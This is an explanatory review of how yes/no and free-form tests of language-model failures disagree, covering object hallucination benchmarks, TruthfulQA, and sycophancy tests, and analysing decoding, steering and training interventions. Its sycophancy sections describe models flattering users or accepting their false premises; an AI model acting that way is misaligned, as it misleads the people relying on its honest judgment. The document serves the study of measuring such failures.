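# When yes/no tests and free-form tests of the same AI failure disagree

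## Two ways to measure one failure

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are known to hallucinate (produce content that contradicts their input or established facts), repeat popular misconceptions, and agree with users who are wrong. Researchers measure these failures either by asking a model closed questions and counting the wrong answers, or by letting it write freely and scoring the text. The two methods can give different results for the same model, and a change that improves one score may barely improve the other.

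In *THRONE*, for example, Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) gave a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input, a photograph of a fruit stall with bananas but no apples or oranges. They asked separately whether the image contained an apple, an orange and a banana, and the model correctly answered no, no and yes. But when they asked for a detailed description, the model described apples on the left of the stand and oranges in the middle and on the right.

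Judged by the questions, the model made no mistake on this image. Judged by the description, it made two. Both are tests for object hallucination, which means stating or confirming that an image contains an object it does not contain. (Hallucination about images is wider than this. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, also count wrong attributes, such as a clock of the wrong colour, and wrong relations between objects.)

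A *discriminative measure* is a score from closed questions, where the model picks or ranks given answers, such as yes or no, A or B, or multiple-choice options. A *generative measure* is a score on text that the model writes freely in response to an open prompt. The distinction depends on the form of the tested model's answer, not on how it is scored. For example, Kaul and colleagues score descriptions by asking other language models, yes or no, whether each object exists according to the text. This is still a generative measure because the tested model wrote the description without being prompted with the name of an object.

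### One token against a long chain

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and whatever text exists so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A procedure picks one token, adds it to the text, and the model computes a new set of probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1–2) × …

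For a yes/no question, the first factor is usually enough. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.2 and "No" a probability of 0.7, the answer is no. A hundred-word description takes more than a hundred choices, and each choice becomes part of the input for the next. The fruit-stall description contains the words "In addition to the bananas, there are also". After those words, another fruit is the natural continuation, whether or not the picture shows one.

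Small error rates also add up over a long text. If a description names ten objects, and each has an independent 5% chance of being absent from the picture, about 40% of such descriptions will contain at least one invented object (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A tester who asked ten yes/no questions instead, with the same 5% error rate, would report 95% accuracy.

### Objects in images: POPE and CHAIR

The standard discriminative test for object hallucination is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023). It uses 500 images from MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects, and has six questions for each image, of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Three questions are about objects in the image and three are about absent objects. The absent objects are chosen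 in one of three ways. The random version uses any absent objects, the popular version uses those most common in the whole dataset, and the adversarial version uses those that most often appear alongside the objects in the image (a fork, say, where there is a dining table).

Scoring treats "yes" as the positive answer. The percentages that Li and colleagues published for one model, InstructBLIP, on the adversarial version imply these counts:

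| | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object present | 1,400 | 100 | 1,500 |
| Object absent | 669 | 831 | 1,500 |

- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: (1,400 + 831) / 3,000 = 74.4%.
- Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right: 1,400 / 2,069 = 67.7%.
- Recall is the share of present objects that the model confirms: 1,400 / 1,500 = 93.3%.
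- The yes-rate is the share of all questions that get a "yes": 2,069 / 3,000 = 69.0%.

Li and colleagues' main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 78.5% here. The 669 cases in the lower left are the hallucinations.

Half of the correct answers are "yes", so a yes-rate far from 50% points to answer bias, a tendency to give one answer whatever the question's content. Another model in the same test, MultiModal-GPT, answered "yes" to every adversarial question. It scored 50% accuracy, 100% recall and an F1 of 66.7%, the same scores a program would get by always answering "yes" without processing the images.

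The generative counterpart is older. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, proposed CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which comes in two versions:

- CHAIR per object = invented objects mentioned / all objects mentioned
- CHAIR per caption = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

Lower scores are better on both measures. The count covers only the 80 kinds of object in MSCOCO's labels, with a list of synonyms so that "player" counts as a person. An object counts as present if the image's labels or human-written captions include it. In Rohrbach and colleagues' example, a captioning model described a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the image had no bench. The caption names three objects (woman, phone, bench) and one is invented, so it scores 0.33 per object and 1.00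 per caption. A second model left out the bench and scored zero on both.

In 2018 a caption was a single short sentence, and between 7.4% and 17.7% of the captions in Rohrbach and colleagues' main test contained an invented object. Researchers now apply the same formulas to much longer text. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) prompts models for a detailed description and allows up to 512 tokens. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) uses the same limit for 500 MSCOCO images. Word matching is less accurate at that length. In the fruit-stall description, it counts a passing mention of "customers" as people in the picture.

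### Truthful answers: TruthfulQA

The *TruthfulQA* benchmark includes both kinds of measure (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). Its 817 questions are designed to elicit popular misconceptions. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, replied that you may develop arthritis. In fact, nothing in particular happens. Each question comes with a set of true reference answers and a set of false ones.

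The main task was to write an answer. The multiple-choice version was an addition that was inexpensive and easy to repeat. In its original form, the tester places each reference answer after the question, one at a time, and records the probability that the model assigns to that exact string of words, so the model doesn't choose an answer itself. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) gives the two usual scores. MC1 uses one true answer and several false ones, and the model gets the point if the true answer has the highest probability. MC2 uses all the reference answers, and the score is the true answers' share of their total probability.

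Some made-up figures for the knuckle question, before and after an imaginary intervention:

| Reference answer | Probability before | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing in particular happens (true, used in MC1) | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Another true wording | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| You may develop arthritis (false) | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Another false answer | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Before the intervention, the arthritis answer ranks first, so MC1 is 0, and MC2 is 0.006 / 0.012 = 0.50. Afterwards, the true answer ranks first, so MC1 is 1, and MC2 rises to 0.006 / 0.010 = 0.60. Both scores improve, although no true answer has become more likely. The four reference answers together account for only about 1% of the model's probability. The other 99% is on wordings outside the test, and the model's written reply may well be one of them.

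Written answers receive two scores, one for truthfulness and one for informativeness. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, and informative if it helps answer the question. Both scores are needed because a model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would be 100% truthful but useless. GPT-3, with a prompt that encouraged helpful answers, was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. The human participant was truthful on 94% and both on 87%.

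Lin and colleagues judged answers by hand and also trained a version of GPT-3 to judge them, which matched the human labels of truthfulness 90–96% of the time in their main checks. Later studies mostly use a general-purpose judge model, a language model that scores another model's free text against written criteria. For example, the judge prompt in *Listen to the Layers* (2026) includes true and false reference answers and an instruction not to count refusals as wrong.

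*Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) calculates a combined score by multiplying the percentage of truthful answers by the percentage of informative ones. With the GPT-3 figures, this gives 58.1% × 63.3% = 36.8%, far above the 21.4% of answers that were both truthful and informative. The product is only right if truthfulness and informativeness are independent, and for GPT-3 they weren't, because many of its truthful answers were uninformative.

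Papers still use the benchmark both ways. *TRACESTEER* (2026) reports both multiple-choice scores and judged written answers, while *No One Size Fits All* concentrates on MC1 to make methods easier to compare. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 post, the benchmark's creators observed that many people now run the multiple-choice test by showing the model all the options at once and asking it to pick one. This format allows test-taking tricks, such as avoiding options that paraphrase each other. The creators found little sign that models were using such tricks, but they recommended a new version with one true and one false option, which *DISCO* (2025) has since adopted. Two papers that both report "multiple-choice TruthfulQA" may therefore have run rather different tests.

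### Sycophancy: A/B items and judged replies

Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or yielding to the user at the expense of truth or frank advice. The usual closed questions for testing it come from a 2022 collection by Ethan Perez and colleagues. In each item, an invented user introduces themselves, states a view, and asks for the model's opinion. *When Large Language Models contradict humans?* (2023) describes how the sets combine topics with identities. The political set, for example, crosses 17 topics with 58 identities. In the A/B format, the sycophantic answer is the letter that matches the user's view.

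*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) scores such items by the average probability of the sycophantic letter. If three items give that letter probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the score is 0.6. Counting the items where that letter is the likelier one would instead give two out of three. The unmodified Llama 2 13B Chat, a chatbot from Meta, scored 0.63. If the invented users split evenly between the two views, a model that ignored the user entirely would score near 0.5 rather than 0, so 0.63 is less alarming than it looks.

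To test written replies, Panickssery and colleagues asked the model open-ended questions. In one, the user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. GPT-4 then rated each reply from 1 to 10 for sycophancy.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, measure feedback against a neutral baseline rather than on an absolute scale. They asked for comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution, once neutrally and again with the user claiming to like or dislike the piece, and had GPT-4 judge whether the comments had become more positive than the neutral ones. If the comments become more positive for 85% of texts when the user likes them and for 25% when the user dislikes them, the sycophancy score is 60 points. This method is attractive because the quality of a poem doesn't depend on who likes it, so any systematic shift comes from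 the user's stated preference.

Two more recent papers use the same prompts to measure what both call sycophancy, but they test for it differently. The prompts are statements with a questionable assumption built in, taken from ELEPHANT, a collection of prompts for testing flattery and undue validation. *SyPS* (2026) has the model answer "agree" or "disagree" and counts each "agree" as sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) lets the model reply freely and has a judge decide whether the reply accepts the user's premise. A model could well do better on one test than on the other, for instance if it answers "disagree" when it has only two options but hedges politely when it can write a whole paragraph.

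### Three kinds of intervention

An intervention is any change meant to reduce a failure. An intervention transfers if its effect on one measure also appears on the other. The interventions considered here fall into three families.

A decoding rule is the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text, and it can be changed without changing the model. Some rules contrast two sets of predictions. DoLa, for example, contrasts predictions from the model's late layers with those from its early layers. *Revealing Perception and Generation Dynamics in LVLMs* (Lyu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a rule that checks each token as the model writes and replaces any that never ranked first in the outputs of the components inside the layers.

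A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers as it runs. Panickssery and colleagues derive theirs from pairs of contrasting answers. A multiplier sets the vector's strength, and reversing the multiplier's sign is meant to weaken the target behaviour instead of strengthening it.

**Further training** adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so the change is permanent. Panickssery and colleagues trained Llama 2 to pick one letter or the other on the A/B items. For vision-language models, researchers usually change the images and instructions in the training data, or how the model learns from them.

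### The puzzle

An improvement on one measure often doesn't appear on the other, even though all three families can alter both the probability of a single "yes" and the course of a long description. When Fu and colleagues applied DoLa to LLaMA2-13B-Chat, its MC2 score rose from 52.1 to 64.4, but its share of truthful written answers rose only from 67.8% to 68.3%. With LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct, MC1 fell slightly, from 38.6 to 37.1, while the share of truthful written answers rose from 60.1% to 64.1%. Kaul and colleagues found that vision-language models that hallucinate less on closed questions often hallucinate more in their descriptions.

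The two kinds of measure sometimes agree. In 2021 Lin and colleagues found that larger models did worse on TruthfulQA in both formats, and took the match as evidence that the trend was not an artefact of human judging. Li and colleagues checked models' yes/no answers against captions from the same models. None of the 1,303 objects for which InstructBLIP answered "no" appeared in its captions, and for MiniGPT-4 only 5 of 1,445 did. InstructBLIP's result is weaker support for the yes/no questions than it looks, because its captions elsewhere in the paper average about eight words, which leaves little room to mention an object it had said was absent.

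There are four main explanations when the scores disagree. The yes/no gain may come from a change in answer habits. If a model that answered "yes" too often now does so less, its accuracy can improve even though it is no better at telling present objects from absent ones. The two tests may also measure different tasks, since a question names the object to look for, while a description requires the model to choose what to mention. A third possibility is that the model has correct information internally that doesn't reach its output. Lyu and colleagues traced one such case through a model's layers and found that the correct colour, "black", was the leading prediction until "red" displaced it in the last two. Finally, the free-form score may miss a real improvement because of crude word matching or a judge model's mistakes.

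## Object hallucination: where yes/no answers and image descriptions disagree

The fruit stall is only one image, so to learn whether yes/no answers and descriptions disagree in general, researchers have to score many models both ways on the same kinds of object. Kaul and colleagues did this for eleven vision-language models. Other groups have since changed one thing about a model and measured the effect on both scores, which is better evidence about the effects of interventions.

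### How THRONE scores a description

THRONE gives the tested model each of the 5,000 images in MSCOCO's 2017 validation set, with the same instruction to describe the image in detail. A judge model then uses only the description to answer yes or no for each of MSCOCO's 80 object classes, which makes 400,000 judgements per tested model.

Kaul and colleagues noticed that judge models of different sizes could give opposite answers about the same description, and that a single judge's answer could change when they reworded the question. So they combine three sizes of FLAN-T5, a family of open language models, with three wordings. They count a judgement only if all nine answers agree. Otherwise they drop that object for that description, which happens in 2–4% of cases for most models. In their manual check, THRONE's error rate was 4.3%, about half of CHAIR's.

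The main score combines precision (the share of objects in the descriptions that are really there) with recall (the share of present objects that the descriptions mention). Both are averages over the 80 classes. Inventing an object is the failure of interest, so precision gets more weight:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

LLaVA-v1.3, an open vision-language model, had a precision of 79.9% and a recall of 65.3%. Its F0.5 score, which combines the two and gives precision more weight, was 76.5. Even among the best models, roughly a fifth of the objects described were not in the image. A person checked 71 of the apparent hallucinations and found that only two were confusions between similar-looking things.

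### Eleven models, two rankings

Across the eleven models, the rank correlation between THRONE and POPE was 0.2, where 1 means both tests rank the models in the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite orders. Kaul and colleagues suspected that the correlation was low partly because POPE covers at most 12 of the 80 classes for any image. They built POPE-C (for "complete"), which covers all 80 classes for every image. Its correlation with THRONE was 0.4.

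Scores on POPE-C are far lower. LLaVA-v1.3's precision was 58.0% on POPE and 7.7% on POPE-C. Kaul and colleagues conclude that POPE badly underestimates hallucination, but part of the drop comes from asking about more absent objects. Suppose an image contains three of the 80 objects, and a model confirms all three but also says "yes" to one in ten absent objects. If it is asked about three absent objects, it makes 0.3 false confirmations on average, and its precision is 91%. If it is asked about all 77, it makes 7.7, and its precision falls to 28% even though its error rate per question is the same. POPE-C is still the fairer comparison with THRONE, because a description can wrongly mention any absent object.

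The correlations Kaul and colleagues report are weakly positive, at 0.2 and 0.4, although they call the two kinds of error "often anti-correlated" in their abstract. With only eleven models, chance is a plausible explanation for any rank correlation between about −0.6 and 0.6, so neither value is distinguishable from no relation. A model's rank on POPE is therefore a poor guide to its rank on THRONE, but the results don't show that models which do better on one tend to do worse on the other.

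The case for opposite movement comes from three pairs of models, each an earlier version and its successor. The successors generally did better on POPE but scored lower on THRONE. Kaul and colleagues also ran THRONE on Objects365, a photo collection with 365 labelled classes that none of the tested models had trained on:

| Earlier and later model | THRONE on MSCOCO | THRONE on Objects365 |
| --- | --- | --- |
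| Adapter-v2 → Adapter-v2.1 | 68.7 → 68.1 | 42.8 → 42.8 |
| MiniGPT4 → MiniGPT-v2 | 75.5 → 75.2 | 44.9 → 46.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.3 → LLaVA-v1.5 | 76.5 → 66.8 | 45.9 → 48.4 |

Two of the three drops on MSCOCO are less than a point. The only large reversal is in the LLaVA pair, where POPE F1 rose from 73.0 to 86.1 while the THRONE score fell by almost ten points. THRONE precision and recall both fell, so LLaVA-v1.5's descriptions contained more invented objects and also left out more of what was there. The published POPE precision and recall imply that LLaVA-v1.3 answered "yes" to about 85% of the questions and LLaVA-v1.5 to about 55%, so answering "yes" less often may explain much of the gain in F1.

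It's hard to say what caused the reversal, because LLaVA-v1.5's developers changed several things at once, including adding standard sets of questions about images to the training data. The reversal also disappears on Objects365, where the later model does better. LLaVA-v1.5 ranks ninth of eleven on MSCOCO and second on Objects365, while no other model moves by more than three places. The two sets of THRONE scores have a rank correlation of 0.90, but only after Kaul and colleagues leave out one outlier, which is almost certainly LLaVA-v1.5. The best-known example of the two measures moving in opposite directions therefore depends on one pair of models and one set of photographs.

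### Training on lists of objects

Kaul and colleagues also tried to reduce hallucination in the LLaVA models. They began every training example made from an image with a list of objects, each marked with a rough location ("bottom left") or the word "absent". The absent objects were ones that often appear alongside those in the picture. At test time, the model writes such a list before answering the question or describing the image.

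Both measures improved. LLaVA-v1.3 went from 73.0 to 82.8 on POPE and from 76.5 to 81.5 on THRONE. For LLaVA-v1.5, they also tested the trained model without the list at test time, and there the two scores moved in opposite directions:

| LLaVA-v1.5 | POPE F1 | THRONE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 86.1 | 66.8 |
| Trained on lists, answers directly | 84.8 | 78.6 |
| Trained on lists, writes a list first | 86.7 | 84.1 |

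The training alone made descriptions much more accurate and yes/no answers slightly worse. This is better evidence that the tests diverge than the model pairs are, because the model and most of its training stay the same. It is also the opposite of the usual worry, since someone who tested only with POPE would have rejected a useful change. Some of the THRONE gain may not carry over to other images, though, because the lists came largely from MSCOCO's labels, so the model was trained on the 80 classes that both tests use.

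### Grounding: one change, sixteen models

Grounding means linking words to places in an image. Several developers had reported, mostly from yes/no tests, that training a model to do this reduces hallucination. Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024) tested the claim in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, holding everything else fixed.

They built four vision-language models. Three used different language models (Llama-3 8B, Phi-3-mini and Vicuna 7B), and the fourth combined Vicuna with a different module for passing on image information, a perceiver-resampler. They then trained each of the four on four mixes of data. The base mix contained 400,000 short captions, 23,000 long descriptions and 170,000 yes/no questions. To this they added one of the following, or both:

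- Referring expressions: 640,000 examples in which the model gives the coordinates of a region from its description, or describes a region from its coordinates.
- Grounded captions: 150,000 captions that include coordinates for the objects they mention.

Earlier tests had mostly used MSCOCO, which is also commonly used for training, so Geigle and colleagues added images from Objects365. They wrote new POPE questions for these images and replaced CHAIR's word matching with a comparison of meanings that could work for 365 classes.

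Their conclusion is that grounding has little to no effect on hallucination by either measure. For captions this is fair. For yes/no questions, the overall picture hides a very regular pattern. Adding referring expressions raised accuracy on adversarial questions, those about absent objects that usually accompany the ones in the picture, in all twelve comparisons (four models, three sets of questions), by 3.1 points on average. It lowered accuracy on random questions in all twelve, by 3.7 points on average. Here are the results on Objects365, with the POPE questions limited to MSCOCO's 80 classes:

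| Model, without → with referring expressions | POPE accuracy, random | POPE accuracy, adversarial | Invented share of objects in long descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 | 83.1 → 76.1 | 65.6 → 71.7 | 30.8 → 29.1 |
| Phi-3 | 81.6 → 78.9 | 73.7 → 74.1 | 27.2 → 27.8 |
| Vicuna | 81.1 → 79.8 | 70.8 → 74.7 | 26.1 → 28.8 |
| Vicuna, perceiver-resampler | 79.4 → 76.4 | 65.1 → 70.0 | 31.5 → 32.8 |

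A model that had become less likely to answer "yes" would produce this pattern on POPE. It would miss more of the objects that are present but wrongly confirm fewer plausible objects that are absent. In the descriptions, the share of invented objects rose for three of the four models, though these changes are small and each comes from a single training run, so they may be noise. Still, a developer who had run only the adversarial questions would have seen every model improve, even though most of the models' descriptions did not.

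Text length affected the hallucination rate far more than grounding did. On Objects365, the models invented 12–17% of the objects in their ten-word captions and 26–35% of those in their descriptions of about 95 words.

Geigle and colleagues also asked the models trained on grounded captions to include object coordinates in their captions. On Objects365, this lowered the share of invented objects by up to 2.4 points, but it also lowered coverage of the labelled objects by 2–4 points. Giving locations didn't reliably stop the models from inventing things. One model gave a box for a woman who wasn't in the painting, and in another picture it placed a box correctly around a rhinoceros but called it an elephant.

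Geigle and colleagues trained on less data than many developers do, and they don't rule out a benefit at larger scale.

### Recent interventions with both scores

Most recent work on object hallucination changes how a trained model generates text rather than retraining it. The usual baseline is visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which runs the model on an image and on a noisy copy, and favours tokens that depend on the clean version. *SDCD* (Xia, Wang and Li, 2026) replaces the noisy copy with one whose patches are shuffled, which removes shapes but keeps textures. *Beyond Attention Imbalance* (Lu, Suo and colleagues, 2026) introduces FLASH, which boosts fine detail in the image information passing through the model and spreads the model's attention more widely. The paper compares FLASH with VCD and two other decoding methods, PAI and SID. *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free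 VLM Hallucination Mitigation* (Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh, 2026) instead edits the weights once to weaken the strongest attention patterns in the model's middle layers.

The table gives six cases from these papers. Where a paper reports the three versions of POPE separately, the table shows their average. Lower CHAIR scores are better.

| Intervention | Model | POPE F1 | CHAIR per caption | Source |
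| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight edit | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 → 86.7 | 31.4 → 28.6 | Tiwari and colleagues |
| Weight edit | InternVL3-8B | 90.9 → 91.1 | 33.8 → 33.2 | Tiwari and colleagues |
| SDCD | LLaVA-1.5 | 79.1 → 82.3 | 55.6 → 18.6 | Xia and colleagues |
| VCD | LLaVA-1.5 | 79.1 → 81.2 | 55.6 → 57.0 | Xia and colleagues |
| FLASH | Shikra | 82.1 → 82.4 | 49.2 → 49.6 | Lu and colleagues |
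| SID | LLaVA-1.5 13B | 86.4 → 85.2 | 42.8 → 41.2 | Lu and colleagues |

Both scores improve in the first three rows. In the next two, POPE improves and CHAIR gets worse, and in the last, CHAIR improves and POPE gets worse. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports another case where both improve. Its method replaces a token when the model's use of the instruction has stopped depending on the image. On average over LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, it raised POPE F1 by 10.2% and cut CHAIR's per-object rate by 35.3%.

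Figures from different papers aren't comparable. Unmodified LLaVA-1.5 gets 82.9% accuracy on random POPE questions in Xia and colleagues' test and 89.0% in Lu and colleagues', a bigger gap than most of the interventions produce. LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra are also old models, from 2023, while Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 date from 2025. Researchers sometimes test newer models only one way. SDCD raised Qwen2.5-VL's F1 on random questions from 77.9 to 83.4, but Xia and colleagues give no CHAIR score for that model, so readers can't tell whether its descriptions improved.

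Some of the improvements are less solid than they look. Tiwari and colleagues ran a useful control in which they weakened randomly chosen attention patterns instead of the strongest ones. On Qwen2.5-VL this shifted POPE F1 by 0.9 points, more than the 0.5 that the real edit gained, so the POPE gain could be chance. The CHAIR gain is more credible: 2.9 points, against 0.1 for the random edit. (Their per-caption rate is lower than their per-object rate, which is barely possible under the usual definitions, so they may have swapped the two labels. The other rate didn't get worse on either model.)

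A different problem with SDCD's large CHAIR gain is that part of it came from the model mentioning less. Xia and colleagues also report an F1 score for the objects in the descriptions, which fell from 72.2 to 70.7 even though far fewer of the objects were invented. If they calculated F1 in the usual way, the share of objects present in the images that the model mentioned dropped from about 64% to 57%.

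### How common is divergence?

Lu and colleagues provide the best basis for a count, because they tested four methods on three models under the same conditions. POPE F1 and CHAIR per caption both improved in five of the twelve combinations and both got worse in two. In three, one improved while the other got worse, and in the remaining two, one score didn't change. With POPE accuracy instead of F1, the number of combinations where the scores moved in opposite directions rises from three to four. The size of the gain on one test only weakly predicted the size of the gain on the other. The rank correlation across the twelve combinations was about 0.3, close to what Kaul and colleagues found across models.

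With VCD and SDCD on LLaVA-1.5 and the weight edit on its three models added (the third, Pixtral-12B, improved slightly on both tests), scores on the two tests moved in opposite directions in four of seventeen cases. The true rate is probably higher, since researchers are more likely to publish a method that does well on both.

But many of these disagreements are tiny. On 500 captions, a common test size, one point in CHAIR per caption is five captions, and half of Lu and colleagues' twelve changes are smaller than that. They also tested every combination on AMBER, a second benchmark for written descriptions. POPE and AMBER's hallucination rate moved in opposite directions in four cases, and POPE and CHAIR also disagreed in only one of those, SID on LLaVA-1.5 13B. On Shikra, three of the four methods made CHAIR worse, while all four improved AMBER. If two free-form tests disagree this often,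 a small disagreement between one of them and POPE is weak evidence of a difference between questions and descriptions.

Offline POPE scores image descriptions, although POPE itself is a yes/no test. The tester takes POPE's lists of present and absent objects and checks which of these objects appear in a description the model has written, without asking the model about them. Cheraghian, Dastmalchi and colleagues (2026) report it in *Beyond Global Editing* for their own method, which removes directions linked to hallucination from a model's activations. On LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR per caption fell from 20.4 to 14.6, and the Offline POPE F-score rose from 90.5 to 91.9. They discuss these as POPE results and refer to POPE's yes/no format, but the table contains only Offline POPE scores. A reader could mistakenly count this as a case where descriptions and yes/no answers both improved, although both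 scores come from descriptions.

Offline POPE also differs from POPE in letting a model say nothing about an object. A model asked about a chair has to confirm or deny it, but a description can leave the chair out. Cheraghian and colleagues' figures imply that unmodified LLaVA-1.5 mentioned only about 64% of the listed objects that were present. With HALC, another decoding method in their comparison, the share fell to about 60%. HALC improved the F-score, which gives most of its weight to precision, but lowered accuracy, which counts every omitted object that is present as an error.

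## The view that the yes/no gain is a change in answer habits

A model that answers "no" too readily on POPE can gain accuracy just by answering "yes" more often. This change would not improve a written description, which contains no yes/no answers. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that the shift toward "yes" explains much of the success of contrastive decoding, the family of decoding rules that includes VCD. They attribute the rest to a side component of the method that makes answers less random.

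### How contrastive decoding works

VCD assumes that a vision-language model falls back on what is typical when it can't make out the image. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, illustrate this with a picture of a black banana among other fruit. As they added noise, "black" became less probable and "yellow" and "green" became more probable. If noise strengthens these habits, subtracting the predictions made from a noisy image should weaken them.

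For each token of the answer, the method works like this:

1. Run the model on the true image and record its raw score for every possible next token.
2. Run it again on a distorted input and record those scores too.
3. Combine the two: new score = (1 + α) × true score − α × distorted score.
4. Discard any token that was too improbable in the first run.
5. Turn the remaining scores into probabilities and choose a token.

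The number α sets the strength of the contrast, and the usual value is 1. Suppose that, for a question about a half-hidden chair, the true image gives "Yes" a score of 1.0 and "No" a score of 1.6, so the model would answer no. With the noisy image, "Yes" gets 0.2 and "No" gets 2.4. The new scores are 2 × 1.0 − 0.2 = 1.8 for "Yes" and 2 × 1.6 − 2.4 = 0.8 for "No", and the answer becomes yes. (These scores are made up.)

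*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes instruction contrastive decoding (ICD), which distorts the instruction instead of the image by adding a misleading line such as "You are a confused object detector". Self-introspective decoding (SID) creates its distortion by keeping only the parts of the image that receive the least attention in the model's early layers.

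Step 4, the plausibility cut-off, keeps a token only if its probability on the true input is at least β times that of the most probable token, where β is usually 0.1. Without this rule, subtraction could promote an absurd word because the distorted input made it even less likely.

### Distorted inputs mostly produce "no"

Yin and colleagues first measured how the distorted inputs change POPE answers. They used LLaVA-1.5 7B with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. On the random questions about MSCOCO images, the model answered "yes" 39.2% of the time with the clean image and 28.2% with the noisy one. VCD subtracts the noisy-image predictions, which lean towards "no", so it pushes answers towards "yes". With VCD, the yes-rate rose to 46.4%.

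Whether that helps depends on how often the model already answered "yes". On the random MSCOCO questions, it answered "yes" too rarely, so accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On adversarial questions about images from GQA, another photo collection, it already answered "yes" to 54.0%. VCD raised that to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Models answered "yes" too rarely on most of the question sets that Yin and colleagues examined, so pushing them toward "yes" usually looks like progress.

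Their figures also undercut the premise that noise induces hallucination. On the random MSCOCO questions, accuracy and yes-rate together imply that the noisy images cut the share of present objects that the model confirmed from about 76% to 55%. The share of absent objects it confirmed fell too, from 2.1% to 1.5%. The noise made the model miss things, not invent them. In an example about counting uncut fruit, the model's answer went from four to three, two and finally none as the noise increased. (The equivalent figures for SID can't be right. They combine a yes-rate of 23.6% with 79.0% accuracy, but on a balanced test a model with that yes-rate can't get more than 73.6% right.)

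### The cut-off makes answers less random

In their main results, Leng and colleagues compared VCD with random sampling, which draws each token in proportion to its probability, rather than with greedy decoding. Random sampling is a poor way to answer a yes/no question. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA gives "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8% when asked about a cell phone that isn't in the image, so sampling gets the answer wrong about one time in eleven. The cut-off would remove "Yes" because its probability is below 9.12%, and the model would then always answer correctly, even without any contrast with a distorted image.

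Much of the published improvement therefore depends on the baseline. Leng and colleagues report that VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on random MSCOCO questions from 83.3% to 87.7%, but greedy decoding alone scored 87.1% in Yin and colleagues' test. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) also samples answers from its contrastive method, which it compares with regular decoding and VCD.

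### Sham methods

To test whether these two effects are enough to produce the gains, Yin and colleagues built methods that have no plausible way of reducing hallucination. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. Another changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close. Here are the results for LLaVA-1.5 7B on MSCOCO, with greedy decoding and the yes-rate in brackets:

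| Method | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 87.1 (39.2) | 85.8 (40.4) | 83.6 (42.6) |
| VCD | 88.6 (46.4) | 86.2 (48.8) | 81.9 (53.1) |
| SID | 87.9 (42.4) | 85.1 (45.1) | 82.3 (47.9) |
| Prompt to answer yes | 87.6 (40.2) | 86.2 (41.6) | 83.7 (44.0) |
| Forced "yes" on close calls | 89.6 (44.2) | 87.3 (46.5) | 83.6 (50.1) |

The forced "yes" beats both real methods on all three sets of questions. The prompt has a smaller effect on this model, but on the 13B version of LLaVA-1.5 it raised accuracy on random questions from 86.7% to 90.2%, compared with 89.2% for VCD.

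The third sham uses only the cut-off, with random sampling and no distorted input. On GQA's random questions it raised accuracy from 83.8% to 85.4%. VCD reached 86.6%, ICD 85.2% and SID 84.9%. On the popular and adversarial questions the sham came within 0.1 points of VCD. Yin and colleagues put the gain from the cut-off at about 2.5%, but the gains in their GQA results for three models range from 1.2 to 1.6 points.

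A sham control shows that something trivial could have produced a method's score, but not that it did, since two methods can reach the same accuracy in different ways. Finding out whether VCD makes a model better at telling present from absent objects requires measuring that ability separately from changes in the model's answer habits.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory was developed for this problem. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets it out, an observer has some amount of evidence on each trial and reports a signal when the evidence exceeds a threshold. For POPE, the signal is an object that is present. A hit is a "yes" to a present object, and a false alarm is a "yes" to an absent one. Two numbers then describe the answers:

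- Sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- Criterion: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

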